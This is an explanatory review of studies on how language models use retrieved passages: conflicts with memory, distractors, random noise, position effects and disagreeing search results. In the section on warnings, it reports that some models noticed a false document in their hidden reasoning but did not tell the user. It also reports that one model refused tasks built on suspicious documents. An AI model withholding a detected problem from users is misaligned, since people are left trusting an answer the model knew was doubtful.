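Researchers who write test documents usually vary one property at a time, such as length or similarity to the question. Hagström and colleagues checked how well such properties predict the ACU. They used Spearman correlations, which measure how consistently two quantities rise and fall together.

No single property predicted the score well on DRUID. The share of the claim's words that recur in the evidence was the best predictor for ConflictQA's supporting passages, but it had little relation to the score on DRUID. References to outside sources made little difference in either dataset. Llama did, however, make less use of long refuting passages in both. The scores changed under the plain prompt, but these relationships stayed largely the same.

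The source of a page was more informative. Both models followed refuting evidence more closely when it came from a fact-checking site. Hagström and colleagues suggest this is because fact-checkers write assertively, address the claim directly and give several arguments, and these features work together. This explanation is plausible, but a correlation cannot confirm it. If they are right, a synthetic test that changes one feature and holds the others fixed will miss much of what makes real evidence effective.

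### Correcting a wrong memory with a real document

The ACU counts movement towards the evidence as desirable whether or not the evidence is true. In the conflicts that Kortukov and colleagues collected between real documents and what the model remembers, the model is wrong and should follow the passage.

The researchers first ask the model each question without a passage. In the Tesla example, it answers malaria. They then remove questions that involve no conflict, using one model to identify correct answers, even if worded differently from the reference answer, and another to identify answers that are compatible with the passage, for example because they are too broad. Finally, they ask the original model the remaining questions again with the passage in its prompt. If it now gives the passage's answer, cholera, it has corrected its memory. If it repeats malaria, it has retained its wrong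 answer. Any other disease counts as an incorrect update.

Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B retained the wrong answer in only 0.1 to 6.2 percent of cases, depending on the model and the question set. GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 3.5 percent, with a high of 12.0 percent on the TriviaQA question set. All these models are old by current standards.

Incorrect updates, in which the model gave a new wrong answer, were far more common. Llama 2 7B and Mixtral each made them about 21 percent of the time and answered correctly about 77 percent of the time. Kortukov and colleagues examined 100 of Mixtral's incorrect updates on Natural Questions and found that 42 were in the wrong format. Another 23 were correct answers marked wrong, 10 because the model had given a second valid answer and 13 because the dataset's own answer was wrong. Genuine mistakes included misreading tables and picking the wrong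 item from the passage. When a real passage contained the answer, these models had more trouble extracting and formatting it than giving up what they remembered.

### Why passages with swapped names met more resistance

Longpre and colleagues found much more resistance in 2021 using edited passages. Their models gave the original answer up to 20 percent of the time when trained on Natural Questions and up to 75 percent when trained on NewsQA. Kortukov and colleagues attribute the difference to their own use of real documents, but the two experiments differ in at least four other ways, each of which could have lowered Kortukov's rate.

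The remembered answers differed in accuracy and probably in strength. Longpre and colleagues counted only questions that the model had answered correctly with the original passage, so the edited passage contradicted a correct answer. The model kept its remembered answer most often on questions from the training set, where it had been trained to give that exact answer. Kortukov and colleagues kept only questions that the model answered incorrectly from memory. A model that names malaria may have a strong false memory or may be guessing, and a document should override a guess more easily.

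The studies also used different models. Longpre and colleagues trained T5, a language model from Google, to answer questions with a single retrieved passage. A retriever does not always find the answer, so this training may have taught T5 to answer from memory when the passage lacked the answer. Longpre and colleagues list retrieval quality during training among the factors that affected reliance on memory. Kortukov and colleagues used models trained to follow instructions and chose the prompt wording that produced the most correct answers. For four of their six datasets, that wording told the model to extract information directly from the context. Model size is a less likely explanation, because larger versions of T5 relied on memory more than smaller ones.

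Scoring accounts for a small part of the gap. Longpre and colleagues required an exact match with the expected answer. When Kortukov and colleagues used exact matching for Llama 2 7B without their filters, its retention rate rose to between 2.1 and 9.2 percent. Exact matching marks "Napoleon's" wrong when the expected answer is "Napoleon", so the test included some correct remembered answers as errors, and the documents gave no reason to change them.

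Xie and colleagues provide a better comparison, because they gave the same models both passages with swapped names and passages ChatGPT had written from scratch. The models largely kept their remembered answers after reading the swapped passages, especially ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2. Given the passage about London and the Washington Monument, ChatGPT still answered Washington D.C. But the same models readily accepted the generated passages. A pilot study with 1,000 examples found no difference between passages written by ChatGPT and by GPT-4.

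The generated and swapped passages were all synthetic, and both kinds often supported a false answer, so being synthetic or false cannot by itself explain the resistance that Longpre and colleagues measured. Xie and colleagues attribute it to the incoherence of the swapped passages. This is the most likely explanation, but the two kinds of passage also differ in other ways. ChatGPT wrote each generated passage to argue for its answer, while the swapped passages came from text that supported the opposite answer.

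Coherence may also matter less for recent models. In Jeripity Venkata's experiment, a single false sentence with no supporting detail almost always changed the answers of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. Real documents probably correct models because of features that well-made synthetic documents can share. Origin may still affect what happens inside a model, though. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) studied contradictory facts stored in the weights and found that interventions worked less well on real-world conflicts than on synthetic ones.

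### When the document also mentions the remembered answer

Unlike most edited documents, a real passage that corrects a model may also mention the model's wrong answer for some other reason. The passages edited by Longpre and colleagues, for example, no longer contain the original answer.

When asked for the main performer at a Super Bowl halftime show, the model answered Beyoncé from memory. It then read a passage in which Coldplay headlined and Beyoncé and Bruno Mars appeared as guests, but it still answered Beyoncé. Kortukov and colleagues noticed many such cases. The wrong answer that Llama 2 7B remembered appeared in 32 to 88 percent of the passages that failed to correct it, but in only 5 to 28 percent of all the passages in the test.

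A model is more likely to keep a wrong remembered answer if the document also mentions it, an effect called parametric bias. One measure of this bias is how much more often a model keeps its wrong answer when the passage contains that answer than when it does not. The difference was 4.0 to 10.7 percentage points for Llama 2 7B, 2.1 to 10.0 points for Mixtral, and as high as 21.4 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo on TriviaQA.

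They then changed the passages in two ways. In the first experiment, they masked the remembered answer wherever it appeared by replacing its first token with a space. In the second, they added the remembered answer after the passage and labelled it "Unrelated text". For example, one question asks which radio station besides BBC Radio 5 will broadcast a game. The passage names 5 Live Sports Extra, and the researchers added "Unrelated text: talkSPORT" below it. The table gives the results for Llama 2 7B.

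| Question set | Extra risk when the passage contains the remembered answer | Wrong answer kept, original passage | Kept after masking | Kept after adding "Unrelated text" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 8.8 points | 1.4% | 0.7% | 12.5% |
| SQuAD | 4.0 points | 0.4% | 0.2% | 12.0% |
| NewsQA | 4.8 points | 0.8% | 0.5% | 7.6% |
| TriviaQA | 8.7 points | 3.4% | 2.9% | 11.0% |
| SearchQA | 6.6 points | 2.2% | 0.7% | 6.6% |
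| HotpotQA | 10.7 points | 1.3% | 0.5% | 7.3% |

Masking reduced retention but did not make the models more accurate. Llama's share of correct answers changed by less than one percentage point on every dataset, and Mixtral's fell slightly on all six. When the models could no longer repeat the remembered answer, they usually gave a different wrong one. Kortukov and colleagues infer that poor reading caused some of the failures that looked like reliance on memory.

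Adding the remembered answer had a much larger effect. On SQuAD, it made Llama 2 7B keep its wrong answer 30 times as often and lowered its share of correct answers from 90.3 to 77.3 percent. With the same addition, GPT-3.5 Turbo kept its wrong answer only 0.4 to 9.5 points more often.

These experiments do not rule out a simpler explanation. A model instructed to extract its answer from the prompt can hardly return "Beyoncé" if the name is not there. Adding any plausible wrong answer to the prompt makes that error easier to make, whether or not the model remembered the answer. A control could add a station that the model had not named from memory. If "talkSPORT" misled the model more often than the other station did, memory would explain the difference. Kortukov and colleagues ran no such control, so their results show that the mention is harmful but leave the role of memory uncertain.

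Real web pages often contain both the current answer to a question and the wrong answer a model remembers, because they describe the past along with the present. For example, a page about the current president of the United States also names earlier ones. Kortukov and colleagues studied questions whose answers change over time, using web pages that contain the current answer. The models' remembered answers appeared on 23 to 34 percent of these pages, and 44 to 62 percent of those answers were wrong. So 10 to 21 percent of the questions had a page with both the current answer and the model's wrong one. Tests that replace every mention of the old answer in a document leave out these cases.

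### How the task changes the outcome

All these experiments treat one response to a conflict as correct, but the right response depends on what the user wants. Someone who asks for a summary of a contract wants the document's content, while someone who asks whether a rumour is true does not want the model to repeat the rumour. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) tested five open models and GPT-5.2, keeping the underlying fact the same and varying the task. The model had to copy a sentence from the passage in one version, answer only from the passage in another, and answer only from its own knowledge in a third.

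They also varied how plausible the contradiction was. Suppose a model attributes the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, to a boulder thrown up by an asteroid impact. A passage attributing them to the gravity of Mars would be a plausible contradiction, and one attributing them to a dance party would be an implausible one.

Contradictions had little effect when the model only had to copy a sentence. When it had to answer from the passage alone, every model did worse if the passage contradicted its memory. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell by about 31 percentage points when the contradiction was implausible, so it was relying too much on memory. When it had to ignore the passage and answer from memory, its accuracy was 89.2 percent if the passage agreed with its memory, 33.7 percent if the passage contained a plausible contradiction, and 71.8 percent if the contradiction was implausible, so in this task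 it was relying too much on the passage.

Differences in instructions could thus explain some of the disagreement between earlier studies. The prompt that Hagström and colleagues tuned for Llama asked whether the evidence supported or refuted the claim, which Llama could answer correctly without judging the claim itself. The prompt for Pythia asked whether the claim was true based on the evidence. Kortukov and colleagues found a low retention rate when the instruction was to extract the answer from the context, but the rate may not be as low when a user simply asks a question.

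Repetition also increased the models' reliance on the document. Sun and colleagues added an explanation of the contradiction to some passages and repeated the text of others until they were about as long. When the task was to answer from the passage, repetition worked about as well as the explanation or better. Generated passages like the one about Néma, which names its answer repeatedly, would probably be less persuasive if they named the answer only once.

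The plausible passages came from existing datasets, while GPT-4o rewrote passages to make the implausible ones. Some of the difference between 33.7 and 71.8 percent may therefore come from GPT-4o's editing rather than plausibility.

### Plausible errors attract fewer warnings

A model can use a document and still warn the user that it looks wrong. In *Choosing a Side Is Not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested how often five recent models do this: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They selected 86 questions in psychology, economics and health that each model answered correctly at least 80 percent of the time without a document. A language model then wrote documents supporting a wrong answer, in styles ranging from a social-media post to a scientific article.

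In a multiple-choice version of the test, the models usually chose the document's wrong answer, and only about a third of the responses mentioned a conflict. The psychology documents misled the models most often, and the models warned about them least often. The models were much better at resisting the false documents in FaithEval, an older benchmark, probably because those documents openly contradict common knowledge. A developer who tested only on FaithEval would overestimate how well these models resist subtler errors.

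The models then carried out realistic tasks, such as drafting an official leaflet from the document. They flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible. Luo and colleagues had the same five models rate plausibility, so the result partly reflects the models' agreement with their own ratings. It still matters in practice because a reader may also miss an error that a model finds plausible. When a document seemed suspicious, Claude Sonnet 5 tended to refuse the task, whereas GPT-5.4 more often completed it and corrected the error.

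In the multiple-choice test, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro also mentioned the conflict much more often in their reasoning than in their explanations for the user. Chat products often hide the reasoning, so the user would see an answer based on the false document with no sign that the model had detected a problem with it.

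## Passages that do not contain the answer

Many retrieved passages neither confirm nor contradict what the model learned in training. In DRUID, for example, about half of the relevant evidence could not settle the claim it was paired with. The model should then look for the answer in another passage or report that it has not found one. How well it does this depends heavily on where the unhelpful passage came from.

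### Random, retrieved and written distractors

*The Power of Noise* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of passage that lack the answer, using the example question of what colour Napoleon's horse was. A distracting passage is related to the question, such as one about the horse of Joséphine, Napoleon's first wife, and can lead the model to give the wrong horse's colour. A random passage comes from anywhere in the corpus and might list release dates for Android phone software.

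Random passages are the easiest to obtain, and researchers still use them to imitate bad retrieval. *Learning to Extract Rational Evidence via Reinforcement Learning for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) mixes up to eight of them with five retrieved passages and reports that its method loses little accuracy. But the wrong passages that real searches return are mostly distracting rather than random, and researchers can collect distracting passages by taking the highest-ranked results that lack the answer.

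A third source is a language model. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write four types of distracting passage. Their instructions to Claude illustrate each type with the question of which city has the Petronas Towers (Kuala Lumpur):

- **Related topic:** a travel agency that sells tickets for the towers has its main offices in Rome.
- **Hypothetical:** the planners of the towers once considered a site in Petaling Jaya, another Malaysian city.
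- **Negation:** Petaling Jaya has many attractions but is not home to the towers.
- **Modal statement:** a singer in a trivia quiz guesses that the towers are in Petaling Jaya.

### A score for distraction

To measure how tempting a passage is, Amiraz and colleagues give a model the question and that passage alone. The prompt tells the model to answer from the passage, not from its own knowledge, and to write "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage lacks the answer. The distracting effect of a passage *p* for a question *q* is the probability that the model fails to abstain:

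DE(*q*, *p*) = 1 − *P*(NO-RESPONSE | *q*, *p*)

A distracting effect of 0 means the model is certain to abstain, and 1 means it is certain to answer. For the question of when a car first had an airbag, the dataset's answer is the 1970s, but one retrieved passage describes airbag patents from the early 1950s. Llama 3.1 8B abstained with a probability of 0.984, so the distracting effect was 1 − 0.984 = 0.016. The smaller Llama 3.2 3B abstained with a probability of 0.314, so the effect was 0.686.

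Amiraz and colleagues call a passage a hard distractor if it scores above 0.8 and a weak one if it scores below 0.2. To test whether the score predicts a loss of accuracy, they added one distractor to a prompt that already contained the passage with the answer. Across seven open models, weak distractors lowered accuracy on Natural Questions by 0.5 to 5.4 percentage points, and hard ones lowered it by 5.9 to 11.5 points. The accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B, the largest model, fell from 81.1 to 75.2 percent with a hard distractor.

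The score is imperfect because a model can fail to abstain for reasons unrelated to the passage. Falcon 3 3B often ignored the instruction to abstain and answered regardless of the passage. Other models may answer from memory. Amiraz and colleagues argue that such behaviour affects all the passages for a question about equally, so the score can still rank them. That argument does not apply to the thresholds of 0.8 and 0.2, which are the same for every question. If a model knows an answer well, even a passage that barely distracts it might count as a hard distractor.

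The ranking of passages by how distracting they were was similar across the seven models, and Amiraz and colleagues infer that distraction depends mostly on the passage. But the same passage could still have very different distraction scores for different models. A passage about the 1987 Porsche 944 Turbo scored 0.11 for Llama 3.3 70B and 1.00 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

### Retrieved distractors compared with generated ones

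Amiraz and colleagues compared the sources on questions from four datasets, with Wikipedia as the corpus. For each question, they ran a dense retriever with and without a reranker, and each time took the highest-ranked passage that did not contain the answer. They also had Claude write one passage of each type. They built another retriever designed to find text related to the question but not to its answer, by subtracting the answer's embedding from the question's. They discarded any passage that contained the correct answer or that a separate model classified as implying it.

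Ordinary retrieval produced some of the most distracting passages on every dataset, and adding a reranker made the retrieved passages more distracting. A passage that both a retriever and a reranker mistakenly rank highly is likely to mislead the generator too. Claude's related-topic passages were among the least distracting, while its modal statements were the most distracting of the generated types. So a researcher who asks a model for on-topic text that omits the answer will probably get an easier test than a good search engine provides.

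For about 48 percent of questions, some other method produced a more distracting passage than retrieval with a reranker did. This figure overstates the advantage of the other methods because it compares one passage with the most distracting of several, some of which also came from a retriever. Still, generated passages are useful when the corpus is small and contains no distracting passages for a retriever to find.

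Retrieved and generated distractors can also mislead in different ways. One question was when the animated series *One Piece* first aired on Cartoon Network (April 2005). The retriever found a passage about a dubbed version that began on the same channel in September 2007. This passage scored 1.00 for all seven models, and Llama 3.2 3B gave the 2007 date even when its prompt included the correct passage. A person who read only the retrieved passage could easily make the same mistake.

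Another question asks which film features the song "On the Road Again". Claude's passage mentions *Smokey and the Bandit II* but calls the connection "just a popular misconception". Falcon 3 3B still named that film, even though its prompt also contained the correct passage. A careful reader could rule out the film from Claude's passage, but could not tell from the *One Piece* passage alone that there had been an earlier broadcast.

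### What training on distractors achieved

Amiraz and colleagues then used the passages to train Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, always with the same 800 questions from Natural Questions and five passages per question. One version of each model trained on the retriever's top five passages, and another on the top five after reranking. A third trained on a hard set of the most distracting passages that any method had produced, with a relevant passage among them half of the time.

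Training on the hard set gave the highest accuracy in seven of eight comparisons on tests that mixed all three kinds of passage, beating training on retrieved passages by up to 7.6 points. The advantage looks different when the test passages are separated by kind, as in these results for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Question set | Retrieved test passages, trained on retrieved | Retrieved test passages, trained on hard | Hard test passages, trained on retrieved | Hard test passages, trained on hard |
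|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 54.9% | 51.8% | 39.1% | 47.6% |
| PopQA | 54.1% | 52.4% | 42.3% | 46.7% |
| TriviaQA | 84.3% | 83.6% | 71.5% | 79.2% |

When tested on ordinary retrieved passages, this model did slightly worse after training on the hard set than after training on retrieved passages. This was also true on the fourth question set, WebQuestions, where it scored 50.7 percent after training on the hard set and 51.1 percent after training on retrieved passages. Training on the hard set helped the smaller model on retrieved passages from TriviaQA and WebQuestions, but not on those from the other two question sets. Most of the overall gain therefore came from test passages made in the same way as the training passages.

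The gain also came mainly from prompts that contained no relevant passage. On such prompts from Natural Questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 32.0 percent after training on the hard set and 21.0 percent after training on retrieved passages. The model could answer these prompts correctly only from memory, and abstaining earned no credit. Training on the hard set made the model better at falling back on its memory, which helps users who want a correct answer from any source. A company that wants answers only from its own files would prefer the model to say that it found nothing.

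### When random passages seemed to help

Cuconasu and colleagues reported in 2024 that adding random passages to the prompt could raise accuracy. They tested four small models on Natural Questions, with a corpus of 21 million Wikipedia passages. They instructed the models to extract an answer of at most five tokens from the documents, or to reply "NO-RES" if no document contained the answer. They cut off every reply after 15 tokens.

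Llama 2 7B answered 56.4 percent of questions correctly when given only the passage that contained the answer. Adding one distracting passage from the retriever lowered its accuracy to 42.8 percent, but adding 14 random passages instead raised it to 58.6 percent. MPT 7B rose from 21.5 to 29.3 percent with four random passages, while Falcon 7B lost accuracy. Llama 2 gained only when the passage with the answer came last, next to the question. When that passage came first, adding 14 random ones reduced its accuracy to 35.3 percent.

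The paper's best-known figure, a relative gain of up to 35 percent, comes from a more realistic test in which Llama 2 received passages chosen by a retriever. It scored 18.7 percent with four of these passages and 25.3 percent after 15 random Wikipedia passages were added, an absolute gain of 6.6 points. Adding random Reddit posts instead gave 27.9 percent, and adding strings of random words gave 26.3 percent. Cuconasu and colleagues advised retrieving three to five passages and filling the rest of the prompt with random text.

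The researchers could not explain the effect with certainty. They found that random passages made the model spread its attention about three times as widely, as measured by entropy, and suggested that overly concentrated attention had been harming its answers. But some of their results suggest a simpler explanation, that the model was failing at something other than finding the information. Random words contain no evidence, so they must have helped in some other way, and 56.4 percent is a low score for questions whose answers are in the prompt.

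### Truncated answers and the reproduction

*The Powerless Noise* (Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments and at first obtained nearly the same results. With the original setup, adding 14 random passages raised Llama 2's score from 56.5 to 58.7 percent. In the test with four retrieved passages, adding 15 random ones raised it from 18.7 to 26.1 percent.

They then improved the setup in steps, always placing the passage with the answer next to the question. First they added a chat template, the markers that separate the user's message from the model's reply and that chat models learn in training. Next they raised the limit on replies from 15 to 100 tokens. Finally they stopped asking for answers of at most five tokens and removed the option to reply "NO-RES". The table shows accuracy with the answer passage alone and with 14 random passages added.

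| Setup | Llama 2 7B, alone | Llama 2 7B, with 14 random | Llama 3 8B, alone | Llama 3 8B, with 14 random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 60.9% | 61.0% | 14.6% | 67.9% |
| Chat template added | 9.1% | 22.9% | 67.5% | 35.2% |
| Limit raised to 100 tokens | 54.7% | 68.9% | 77.7% | 80.8% |
| Length request and "NO-RES" removed | 81.3% | 78.9% | 87.0% | 85.1% |

With the original prompt, adding random passages raised Llama 3's score by more than 50 points because it made malformed replies less common. The passages did not help the model answer the questions. When Llama 3 had only the answer passage, 73.6 percent of its replies were placeholder text, such as a row of underscores followed by a note to extract at most five tokens. The model was continuing the prompt as if it were a form to fill in.

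With the chat template, both models began their replies with an introduction, and the 15-token limit often cut them off before they reached the answer. One reply to a question about candidates in Georgia used all its tokens to cite the document's number and title. The share of Llama 2's wrong replies that were cut off rose from 53.6 percent without random passages to 68.8 percent with 14 of them. For Llama 3, the share rose from 46.0 to 73.6 percent, and its accuracy fell by almost half. Much of that fall came from unfinished replies, so the scores alone exaggerate how much random passages harm Llama 3.

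Llama 2 still appeared to benefit from random passages when its replies were longer. Without random passages, 51.7 percent of its wrong replies contained "NO-RES", even though the answer was in the prompt. Sometimes it gave a reasonable answer and then added "NO-RES". When Mazuryk and colleagues removed both the "NO-RES" option and the request for a short answer, Llama 2 scored 81.3 percent with the answer passage alone, and adding random passages slightly lowered its accuracy.

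Other newer models showed no benefit even with the original prompt. The revised setup in this table combines all the changes above.

| Model | Original prompt, alone | Original prompt, with 14 random | Revised setup, alone | Revised setup, with 14 random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 75.9% | 72.4% | 85.7% | 84.4% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 71.3% | 68.6% | 85.7% | 83.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 59.6% | 52.3% | 87.1% | 86.8% |

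One small gain remained when the prompt was reworded to let the model say it was unsure. Adding 14 random passages raised Qwen 2.5's score from 76.1 to 78.4 percent, while the other models' scores stayed level or fell.

Cuconasu and colleagues compressed the models they tested by storing each weight in 4 bits. Mazuryk and colleagues conclude that this compression did not cause the accuracy gain from random passages. Their results support this conclusion for MPT, which gained with and without compression, but less clearly for Llama 2. Without compression, adding 14 random passages left Llama 2's accuracy unchanged in one run and lowered it from 60.9 to 53.6 percent in another.

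Mazuryk and colleagues tested the revised setup only with the answer passage and random ones, not with the mixture of retrieved and random passages that produced the 35 percent figure. That figure came from a test with the original prompt and 15-token limit, so refusals and truncated replies probably explain much of its gain too. The newer models in the reproduction have only 7 or 8 billion parameters, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses in *Lost in the Noise* give no reason to expect larger models to benefit from random passages. Developers therefore have little reason to add random text to their prompts.

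### Position in the prompt

Language models tend to make better use of a passage at the beginning or end of a prompt than of one in the middle. Researchers call this positional bias. *The Power of Noise* found a very strong bias in Llama 2 when the answer passage was among 18 distracting ones. The model scored 37.8 percent when that passage was next to the question, 23.5 percent when it was furthest away, and 18.0 percent when it was in the middle.

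In *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025) tested whether positional bias matters when a retriever chooses the passages. They began with a controlled experiment on Qwen 2.5 7B. Each prompt had one relevant passage and four distractors, with position 5 next to the question.

| Distractors | Relevant passage at 1 | At 2 | At 3 | At 4 | At 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
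| All weak | 80.8% | 79.0% | 79.2% | 79.9% | 82.7% |
| One hard, at position 3 | 75.1% | 73.8% | – | 72.4% | 76.7% |
| One hard, at position 5 | 72.9% | 71.5% | 71.6% | 73.2% | – |

With weak distractors, accuracy varied by 3.7 points, from 79.0 to 82.7 percent. This is far less than the 20-point variation for Llama 2, but the prompts were much shorter. A hard distractor at the beginning or end was also more likely to elicit an answer from the model than one in the middle, and it was usually more harmful at position 5 than at position 3.

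In the realistic test, Cuconasu and colleagues gave four models the top five passages from a dense retriever with a reranker. They compared a random order with the retriever's order, its reverse and two orders based on the controlled experiment. One of these put the highest-ranked passages where a relevant passage had helped most, and the other put them where a distractor had done least harm. For all four models, no other order scored significantly differently from the random order. With Llama 3.3 70B, for example, all five orders scored between 74.3 and 75.5 percent.

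Cuconasu and colleagues attribute this to the passages that retrievers rank highest. The dense retriever put at least one hard distractor in the top ten for 62.8 percent of questions, and adding the reranker raised this to 65.5 percent. Keyword search did so for 50.5 percent, but it also found fewer relevant passages. With the reranker, the share was 76.0 percent for Natural Questions and PopQA but 44.6 percent for TriviaQA.

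Because a retriever's ranking does not reliably separate relevant passages from hard distractors, an order that favours the highest-ranked passages favours both. In the controlled experiment, moving the relevant passage from position 2 to position 5 raised the score by 3.7 points. Moving a hard distractor from position 3 to position 5 lowered the score by about 2.3 points when the relevant passage was in one of the first two positions.

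This probably explains part of the result, but retrieved passages also differ from the controlled ones in how many are relevant. A search often returns several relevant passages, so one of them may land in a good position whatever the order. If it returns none, no order can put the answer in a good position. The experiment does not separate these explanations.

The evidence that position matters less in realistic conditions is also weaker for Qwen 2.5 than for the other models. Its scores ranged from 68.5 percent in the retriever's order to 71.7 percent in the best order. That spread of 3.2 points is nearly as wide as in the controlled experiment. The three Llama models had spreads of 0.7 to 2.2 points, but they were less sensitive to position in the controlled experiment too. When Cuconasu and colleagues used ten passages instead of five, one order scored significantly higher than shuffling,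 71.0 percent compared with 68.9 percent. They made more than 50 such comparisons at the 5 percent level, so chance alone could easily produce one significant result. Developers can expect at most a small gain from reordering the passages.

Cuconasu and colleagues found that for more than 60 percent of questions, the top ten retrieved passages included a hard distractor, meaning one that scored above 0.8 when Qwen 2.5 7B read it alone. They conclude that retrievers return passages that lower accuracy for these questions, but the measurement doesn't fully support this, because the model may still find the answer elsewhere in a full prompt. In the controlled experiment, it did so in 71 to 77 percent of cases even with a hard distractor present.

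### Building realistic noise

A controlled benchmark could predict real performance better if its irrelevant passages resembled those that searches return, in similar proportions. In *Magic Mushroom*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to build such a benchmark from 7,468 questions in Natural Questions and 3,925 in HotpotQA. The HotpotQA questions require facts from more than one passage. For each question, the researchers prepared ten passages with the answer, which GPT-4 rewrote from the original evidence, and four types of passage that they call noise.

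| Type of noise | How Zhang and colleagues made it | Passages per question |
|---|---|---|
| Distracting | GPT-4 replaced the facts needed for the answer with false ones and reworded the passage | 10 |
| Low quality | They changed facts in related Wikipedia passages, or chose passages with little content or broken formatting | 7 |
| Inconsequential | They took nearby paragraphs from the same Wikipedia page, and GPT-4 checked that these were accurate and lacked the answer | 7 |
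| Irrelevant | They took passages from Wikipedia pages for other questions | 7 |

"Distracting" passages here are ones that assert a wrong answer, much like the passages with swapped names that Longpre and colleagues made. The distractors of Amiraz and colleagues mostly just lead the model towards a wrong answer without stating it. The inconsequential passages are closest to what a real search returns when it finds text on the right topic that lacks the answer. For example, one system was asked when England allowed Catholic churches again. The correct answer is 1850, but the system answered 1534, which an accurate paragraph about the same history gives as the year of England's break with Rome.

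Zhang and colleagues put ten passages in each prompt and varied the share of noise. On single-passage questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 84.1 out of 100 with no noise, 73.9 when half of the passages were noise, 44.9 when nine were, and 18.0 when all ten were. It scored 36.8 without any documents, so a prompt with only noise was worse than no retrieval. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, scored 81.5 when half of the passages were noise, but it also fell to 17.9 when all were. Passages with a false answer lowered scores the most, and irrelevant passages lowered them the least.

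Accuracy fell fastest once noise made up more than half of the prompt, and Zhang and colleagues call 50 percent a critical threshold. But at 50 percent noise, their prompts still contained five rewritten versions of the correct evidence. A real search may find that evidence only once, so the threshold may differ in a deployed system.

They checked separately whether the proportions and the passages were realistic. For the proportions, they measured which types of passage three retrievers returned for questions on different subjects. The mix varied so much with the subject, the retriever and the number of passages that no single mix could represent every case. They therefore designed four scenarios, guided by what they call coarse-grained statistics. The scenarios use round percentages, and one deliberately overstates the share of false passages as a stress test, so they are informed guesses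 about typical searches rather than measurements of particular ones.

To check that GPT-4 had followed its instructions, two people reviewed each passage it had rewritten or altered and kept the passage only if both approved. They checked that rewritten evidence preserved its meaning, that false passages replaced the answer, and that the grammar was sound. They did not compare the passages with pages returned by a search, so a passage could be approved even if no retriever would find one like it.

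The mix of passages greatly affects the score. Llama 3.1 8B scored 75.2 in one scenario and 46.8 in another, although three of the ten passages contained the answer in both. The main difference was that the harder scenario had three passages with a false answer and the easier one had one. To predict how a deployed system will perform, a developer would need to know how often its searches return false answers. For a system that searches Wikipedia, three in ten is probably far too high an estimate.

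## Retrieved documents that disagree with one another

The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues mixed true passages with false ones in fixed proportions. Real search results also conflict, but often each page was accurate when it was written. Google's results for how many countries recognise same-sex marriage included pages that said 37, 38 and 35. The pages date from different times, and the number had changed.

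### How search results disagree

In *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) sorted disagreements like this one by cause, which determines what a good answer should contain. Their dataset, CONFLICTS, has 458 queries from four earlier datasets, with an average of 9.2 Google results per query. Two annotators with linguistic expertise labelled each query independently and then resolved their differences, and a third reviewed the result.

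| Type | Queries | Example query | What the results contain | What the answer should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 | When did the Titanic set sail? | "10th April 1912" and "April 1912" | Give the answer directly |
| Complementary answers | 115 | Is public transport faster than driving in cities? | Bus lanes can make the bus faster; US drivers get to work in about half the time | Combine the answers |
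| Differing opinions or research results | 115 | Is fasting beneficial for people with diabetes? | Small studies found benefits; other advice is that diabetics should not fast | Present both sides neutrally |
| Outdated information | 62 | How many countries have recognised same-sex marriage? | 37, 38 and 35 | Use the most recent figure |
| Misinformation | 5 | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? | 4 April 2017 and 30 May 2017 | Ignore the false date |

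Cattan and colleagues found only five cases of misinformation, probably because search engines rank unreliable pages lower. The *Prison Break* example looks like an honest mistake. According to another result, the season ended on 30 May.

By this scheme, 297 of the queries (65 percent) have conflicting results. That count includes queries with complementary answers, which one person could accept together. Excluding these leaves 182 queries (40 percent). Cattan and colleagues warn that the proportions reflect their choice of queries, which they drew from datasets known to produce conflicts. CONFLICTS therefore shows the kinds of disagreement a search can return, but not how often each occurs.

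*Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2024) gives a better estimate of how often retrieved documents conflict. The researchers took 1,510 questions that an earlier dataset had marked as unambiguous, searched Google for each, and asked crowd workers whether the top ten results suggested more than one answer. The workers said yes for about 25 percent of the questions. For example, the results for a question about when Kendrick Lamar's first album came out pointed to July 2011, June 2003 and the end of the 2010s. Conflicts arose for almost 40 percent of questions beginning with "how" but only about 20 percent of those beginning with "who".

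The 25 percent includes questions whose search results are compatible, because Liu and colleagues counted a conflict whenever a reader would give different answers after reading different results. The workers also saw only the short snippets that Google displays, which can make compatible pages look contradictory. Cattan and colleagues give the example of a search for when Toyota "first came", for which the snippets mention 1933, 1937 and 1955. The full articles show that the dates belong to different events, such as the founding of a division and the release of a first car. The share of questions with a real contradiction is therefore probably below 25 percent. Only one worker labelled each question, and agreement with an expert on a sample of 50 was moderate to good (a Cohen's kappa of 0.615, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

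### Conflicts made by changing one fact

Researchers can create a disagreement by replacing the answer in some of the retrieved passages, so that every question has one true answer and at least one false one. Few of the conflicts in CONFLICTS have that form. Only 67 of the 297 have a single correct answer, and in 62 of those the wrong answer is outdated. These numbers depend on the choice of queries. Most conflicts in Liu and colleagues' dataset of questions with short factual answers are between different names, dates or places, which replacing answers can at least imitate on the surface.

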